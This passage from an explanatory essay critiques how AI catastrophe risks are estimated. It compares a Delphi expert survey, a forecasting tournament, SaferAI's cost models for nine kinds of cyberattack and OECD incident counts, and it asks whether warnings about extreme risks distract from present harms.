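Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10 per cent, but all 24 stayed at 5 per cent or more. The 24 include exposure to toxic content, AI systems that work less well for some groups than for others, and fraud and scams, which were between 5 and 10 per cent with mitigations.

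### What the 21 per cent includes

The 21 per cent figure for weapons and cyberattacks covers more than the chance of a million deaths. An expert could have chosen the top severity level while imagining an engineered pandemic, a power failure across several countries or a loss of $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and that some may have focused on money because it is easier to quantify. They report one combined probability for each risk, so we can't tell how much of the 21 per cent is about deaths.

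Financial loss is probably the easiest way for a harm to count as catastrophic, and a very bad hurricane would qualify. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot with six experts because some AI risks may already cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, since a loss of $50 billion is too large to count as severe but too small to count as catastrophic.

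The kinds of harm at each level are not equally bad either. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Lower down, at level 2, election interference is grouped with a loss of $10,000 to $1 million, so the average AI-related investment scam reported to the FBI falls at the same level as election interference.

The published scale also doesn't specify whether a loss must come from one event or can accumulate over the five years. At least one expert thought in yearly totals, and predicted in a comment on discrimination that mitigations would struggle to keep losses below $20 billion a year. That amount falls in the gap between levels 4 and 5, but over five years it adds up to $100 billion, which counts as catastrophic.

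For fraud, it matters a great deal whether an estimate covers a single event or the combined losses from many. No single fraud could plausibly cost $100 billion, but people reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would come to about $104 billion in the United States. Only $893 million of the 2025 losses came from complaints that mentioned AI. Those losses would have to grow by a factor of about 2.3 every year for the total from 2026 to 2030 to reach $100 billion, though including worldwide and unreported losses would lower the required growth. An estimate of 5 to 10 per cent is therefore reasonable if it covers all AI-assisted fraud, but far too high if it covers only a single theft.

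When mitigations are in place, weapons and cyberattacks are at most about 2.4 times as likely as fraud to be catastrophic. The ratio would surely have been much larger if the question had been about a million deaths, since it is hard to see how scams could kill that many people.

Saeri and colleagues also warn that the weapons category is very broad. It covers lone criminals using ordinary AI tools as well as governments building autonomous weapons. Someone who expects a disastrous war between states would give the category a high rating, even though Bostrom would class that danger as Type-2a, not easy destruction. The category also overlaps with "dangerous capabilities", which covers harm that AI could cause through misuse, misalignment or accident. A pathogen designed with AI help plausibly belongs in both, so adding the two figures, 21.0 and 21.5 per cent, would count some disasters twice.

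### Averages across levels and experts

The average severity ratings don't show most of the difference between these risks. False information scored 3.44 and weapons and cyberattacks scored 3.49, although the experts thought a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks was over 60 per cent more likely. The averages are so close because each step up the five-level scale adds one point, even the step from level 4 to level 5, which may mean a million more deaths. A risk that is certain to be "substantial" scores 3, the same as one with equal chances of being negligible or catastrophic.

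The chance of catastrophe is also an average across experts. If 80 out of 100 experts said 5 per cent and the other 20 said 85 per cent, the average would be 21 per cent, although nobody had given an answer near it. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes are, and that three rounds of discussion didn't resolve this.

The format may also have raised the answers. People who divide points among several boxes tend to put a few in each, even when one box describes something extraordinary. This could partly explain why no risk fell below 5 per cent. One expert on toxic content wrote that a catastrophe from that source alone was unlikely within five years and would need something like widespread institutional collapse, but still gave it a small probability.

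Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, as Saeri and colleagues point out. These experts also rated only their own subjects, and people often consider their own subject especially important. But someone who has never worked on malware or pathogens may be a poor judge of what AI adds to them. The bias is a reason to lower the numbers somewhat, but we don't know by how much.

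### From 24 risks to one headline

Saeri and colleagues didn't estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer a high one from the number of risks above 10 per cent. The 18 risks above that level are not independent, because the same pandemic could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and governance failure. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. If all the catastrophes tended to happen together, it could be as low as 21.5 per cent, the highest figure for any single risk.

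Saeri and colleagues chose the 10 per cent line only to make 24 distributions easier to compare, and they note that a small change in the definitions could move some risks across it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary for general readers, puts the result for the 18 risks at the top of its list of takeaways but defines a catastrophe further down. A reader who stops at the list could easily think that each of the 18 has a 10 per cent chance of killing millions.

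Saeri and colleagues also argue that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many systems of risk regulation. MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, goes further in a heading, calling the risks "far above standard tolerability thresholds". A 10 per cent chance over five years is about 2.1 per cent a year, and no regulator would license a dam with that annual chance of killing a million people.

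The standards that Saeri and colleagues cite come from American dam safety, where engineers compare the yearly chance of a failure with the number of people it would kill. The survey's figures can't be compared directly with such a standard because they include financial losses and damage to privacy. The conclusion may still be right. Even if only one-hundredth of the 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks concerned a million deaths, the yearly chance would be about 1 in 2,400, which is far too high for a dam. But the survey would support this argument better if it had asked about deaths separately.

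### The gap between the survey and a forecasting tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced much lower estimates. It brought together experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, and defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues cite its estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 as 0.01 per cent from the superforecasters and 0.35 per cent from the AI experts.

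| | Delphi survey | Persuasion Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Late 2025 | 2022 |
| Participants | AI risk specialists | Superforecasters and experts |
| Catastrophe | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable damage to society | About 800 million deaths |
| Cause | Each of 24 risks separately | AI as a whole |
| Estimate by 2030 | 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks | 0.01 to 0.35% |

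The survey's figure is 60 times the tournament's higher estimate and 2,100 times its lower one. The difference in thresholds could explain the whole gap. If the probability of a disaster falls with its size as a power law, raising the threshold from one million to 800 million deaths divides the probability by 60 when the exponent is about 0.6, and by 2,100 when it is about 1.1. Exponents estimated from records of data breaches, cyber incidents and terrorist attacks range from 0.7 to 1.4, so neither value is unusual, although those records are a poor guide to pandemics.

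This calculation assumes that the whole 21 per cent is about deaths, which is very unlikely. If only a tenth of it is, the chance of a million deaths is 2.1 per cent, six times the tournament's higher estimate. The 60-fold gap would then combine a factor of ten, because the survey also counts money and damage to society, and a factor of six, because its death threshold is lower. Both factors come from how a catastrophe is defined, and nobody knows how large each one is.

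Other differences could matter as much. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters used the same threshold and still differed by a factor of 35, so the choice of participants alone can have a large effect. The tournament's forecasters also answered before the release of ChatGPT, when the best AI models could do far less. And the tournament reported each group's median, whereas the survey reported averages, which a few very high estimates can raise. However, the tournament's forecasts covered about eight years and the survey's only five, which should have made the tournament's estimates higher.

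An expert could consistently give both answers, so the difference between the tournament and the survey doesn't prove that the survey's experts exaggerate or that the danger has grown 60-fold since 2022. The best way to find out would be to ask the same people about one million, ten million, 100 million and 800 million deaths, and separately about financial harm.

Saeri and colleagues describe estimates from forecasting platforms as broadly consistent with their own, within an order of magnitude. Their example is a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Its threshold for deaths is a thousand times lower than the survey's, while its threshold for financial losses is twice as high. Agreement within an order of magnitude is also a weak test here, because any figure from 2.1 per cent upwards is within a factor of ten of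 21 per cent.

### Forecasting one harm at a time

A forecast is easier to interpret when it covers only one kind of harm. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had also run the tournament, asked experts and superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than a stated number of people. The experts thought this chance would rise considerably if AI models matched leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. They also thought that combining safeguards on the models with checks on synthetic DNA orders would remove most of the increase.

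This question asked specifically about an epidemic, so experts could not count a financial loss instead. They also gave estimates with and without the new AI ability, and the difference shows how much of the risk they attributed to AI. In the Delphi survey, by contrast, the two scenarios differ in how much governments and companies do about AI. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the mitigations vague, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind when they lowered their estimates from 21 to 12 per cent.

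A narrow question has its own weaknesses. The forecast covers all human-caused epidemics, including those from laboratory accidents as well as attacks. It leaves out cyberattacks and fraud, so estimating the total risk from AI misuse would require many such forecasts and some idea of how they overlap. Forecasters can also be wrong about when the condition will be met. Most of the experts expected models to need years to match the virologists, but tests suggested that one model already had.

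### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues, a team from the research organization SaferAI and 11 other institutions, divided the problem into smaller parts. Their 2025 report contains nine models, each of one kind of cyberattack:

- phishing by amateurs
- theft of data with stolen passwords that the attacker has bought
- break-ins by criminals whose business is getting access to companies' networks
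- attacks that flood a website with traffic until it stops working
- ransomware against small companies
- ransomware against large companies
- sabotage of a small infrastructure site
- sabotage of a large infrastructure site
- espionage by the most capable states

Every model has the same four factors:

**expected damage a year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

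This is close to the formula for expected deaths used earlier for easy destruction, but it measures damage in dollars. Because the factors multiply, modest changes in each can produce a large change in expected damage. If AI increased each factor by half, expected damage would be about five times as high.

Small improvements at each step of an attack can also greatly raise its overall chance of success. Murray and colleagues break each attack into steps, such as getting in, moving through the network and stealing or encrypting data, and assume the attacker must succeed at every one. With ten steps and an 80 per cent chance at each, the whole attack works 11 per cent of the time. If AI raises the chance at each step to 90 per cent, the attack works 35 per cent of the time, more than three times as often.

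The team first estimated each factor without AI, using police data, security companies' reports and past cases. It then asked how the factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular task on one of two tests of hacking skill. For ransomware against small companies, nine human experts answered in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, with reasons and ranges, so the team didn't repeat the process for the other eight risk models. For those, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates in the roles of five different security experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

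In seven of the nine models, expected damage was higher with the AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. Phishing had the largest proportional increase. None of the four factors was consistently the most important, and neither skilled attackers nor amateurs consistently gained more from AI.

The largest increase was for phishing, but that result needs some caution. Murray and colleagues measured AI ability with two tests of technical hacking, and they note that neither covers social engineering (tricking people), which is the main skill in phishing. The result is still plausible, since AI clearly writes convincing messages, but it comes more from the simulated experts' general knowledge than from the test scores.

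The two models in which AI appeared to reduce the damage covered espionage and ransomware against large companies. One explanation is that AI tools in 2025 sometimes misled or slowed down skilled attackers. Some of the apparent reduction may also arise because Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which had allowed for rare, very large losses. Leaving out such losses can lower the expected loss even when the typical loss rises. For example, if an attack usually costs $1 million but has a 1 per cent chance of costing $1 billion, the expected loss is about $11 million. If a simulated expert replaces this with a narrow range around $2 million, the typical loss doubles but the expected loss falls by more than 80 per cent.

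The team could compare human estimates with Claude's in only one model. The probabilities differed by less than 6 per cent on average, but Claude's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the humans' expected increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times Claude's. The human estimates may be wrong, since only nine people gave them and some were much more confident than they should have been, given how far their answers were from the others'. But the gap means that the results from the other eight models could be much too low.

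### What expected damage shows and hides

Expected yearly damage is useful to a company or government that wants to know where AI helps attackers most. The four factors also show what a defense would have to change. If most of the increase in damage comes from more attempts, blocking them automatically may help. If it comes from larger losses per attack, backups may help more.

The measure also doesn't show how far the average can be from the typical outcome. In the human experts' estimates for ransomware, the average was so much higher that it fell outside the middle half of the range. Murray and colleagues also publish the full ranges, which show this gap.

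Results expressed as multiples of the damage without AI don't show how large that damage was. If AI triples the damage from an attack that used to cost $1 billion a year, it adds $2 billion a year. A 30 per cent increase in the damage from an attack that used to cost $10 billion a year adds $3 billion, but looks much smaller on a chart of multiples.

The models measure only economic loss. Murray and colleagues mention that cyberattacks can also cause psychological and physical harm, including deaths, but they use dollars throughout to keep the models consistent. They also favored kinds of attack that have been common in the past, which gives them more data but leaves out the most extreme possibilities. For example, the sabotage models cover one site at a time, not a failure of power grids on several continents. Together, the nine models give a reasonable picture of bounded harm but almost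 no information about a Type-1 vulnerability.

Even for bounded harm, Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They call the results illustrative and say they published them so that experts can pinpoint where they disagree. Their data on the world without AI are poor, since attackers rarely describe their failures and victims often keep quiet.

The AI systems they assessed are also out of date. The best one solved 55 per cent of the tasks on the first test, and another solved 12.5 per cent on the second. Since then, models have completed AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, including the one against Zero Energy. Murray and colleagues did estimate the damage if AI could reliably solve every task on both tests, and found higher risk than with the 2025 systems. That estimate is probably closer to the present situation, but the human experts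 were least certain about it.

### Counting incidents in the news

Incident databases record what has happened, which avoids the problem of expert judgment. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents and hazards. A hazard is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, gives the monitor's totals as about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026.

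The number of records rose by about 70 per cent in 2025, and the monthly rate rose by about another 50 per cent in 2026. Harm may not have risen as quickly, because the count also depends on press coverage. Software finds the news reports, classifies them and groups those about the same event. If journalists become more interested in AI, they will cover incidents they would once have ignored, or mention AI in stories they would once have reported simply as fraud. If the press had reported 1 per cent of incidents in 2024 and 1.7 per cent in 2025, the count would have risen by 70 per cent with no change in the number of incidents. The World Internet Conference gives a similar warning in a note, and adds that changes in how the monitor collects reports can also affect the totals.

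Press coverage also determines which incidents appear. A fake video of a presidential candidate is widely reported, but a fake nude of a schoolgirl may never reach a newspaper, and her family may prefer it that way. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, almost five times the monitor's worldwide count, even though most came from one country. The monitor is useful for finding new kinds of harm and seeing roughly how common they are in the news, but not for counting victims.

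A count of records also doesn't measure severity. Millions of sexualized images from one chatbot might produce only a handful of records, about as many as a few embarrassing mistakes by a politician's AI assistant.

The World Internet Conference partly avoids this problem by separating criminal misuse from catastrophic risk. For criminal misuse, it reports many incidents, rapid growth and substantial actual harm. For catastrophic risk, it finds limited real-world exposure, and most of the evidence comes from tests of AI abilities and expert assessments. A rising incident count is therefore evidence mainly about criminal misuse.

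The report recommends reacting quickly to frequent, local harms to stop them spreading, and, for harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, testing models before release and keeping ways to shut them down. It sets no numerical thresholds, and the boundary between the two categories is not entirely clear. It classes access to dangerous knowledge as criminal misuse and the spread of dangerous capabilities as catastrophic risk, so a terrorist who got help with a pathogen from an AI model could fit either category.

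The agreement between these sources is a little weaker than it seems, because some of the same people worked on them. Malcolm Murray, the lead author of the cyber models, is also one of the many co-authors of the Delphi study and contributed to the World Internet Conference report.

### Whether extreme risks distract from present ones

Some critics argue that talk of human extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. If they are right, grouping small and extreme harms in one category could be bad for victims of fraud and harassment even if every estimate in it were accurate.

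The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether reading about catastrophic risks from AI makes people less concerned about its immediate harms. In survey experiments published in 2025, they showed some participants headlines about catastrophic risks and others headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were generally more worried about immediate harms to begin with.

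This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whatever they heard about last. It is weaker evidence about governments and companies. A person can worry about two things at once without worrying less about either, but a regulator with 20 inspectors has to decide where to send them, and a legislature has time for only so many bills. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people read a few headlines, while the critics are mostly concerned about years of coverage.

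In the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, risks ranked differently by average severity than by how many experts named them as top concerns. When limited to three top concerns, 26.8 per cent of experts chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth out of 24, although it was only twentieth by average severity. Experts could rate every risk as severe, but the limit of three made them choose between risks. Decisions about money and staff are more like that choice, and no experiment has yet shown whether warnings about catastrophe change them.
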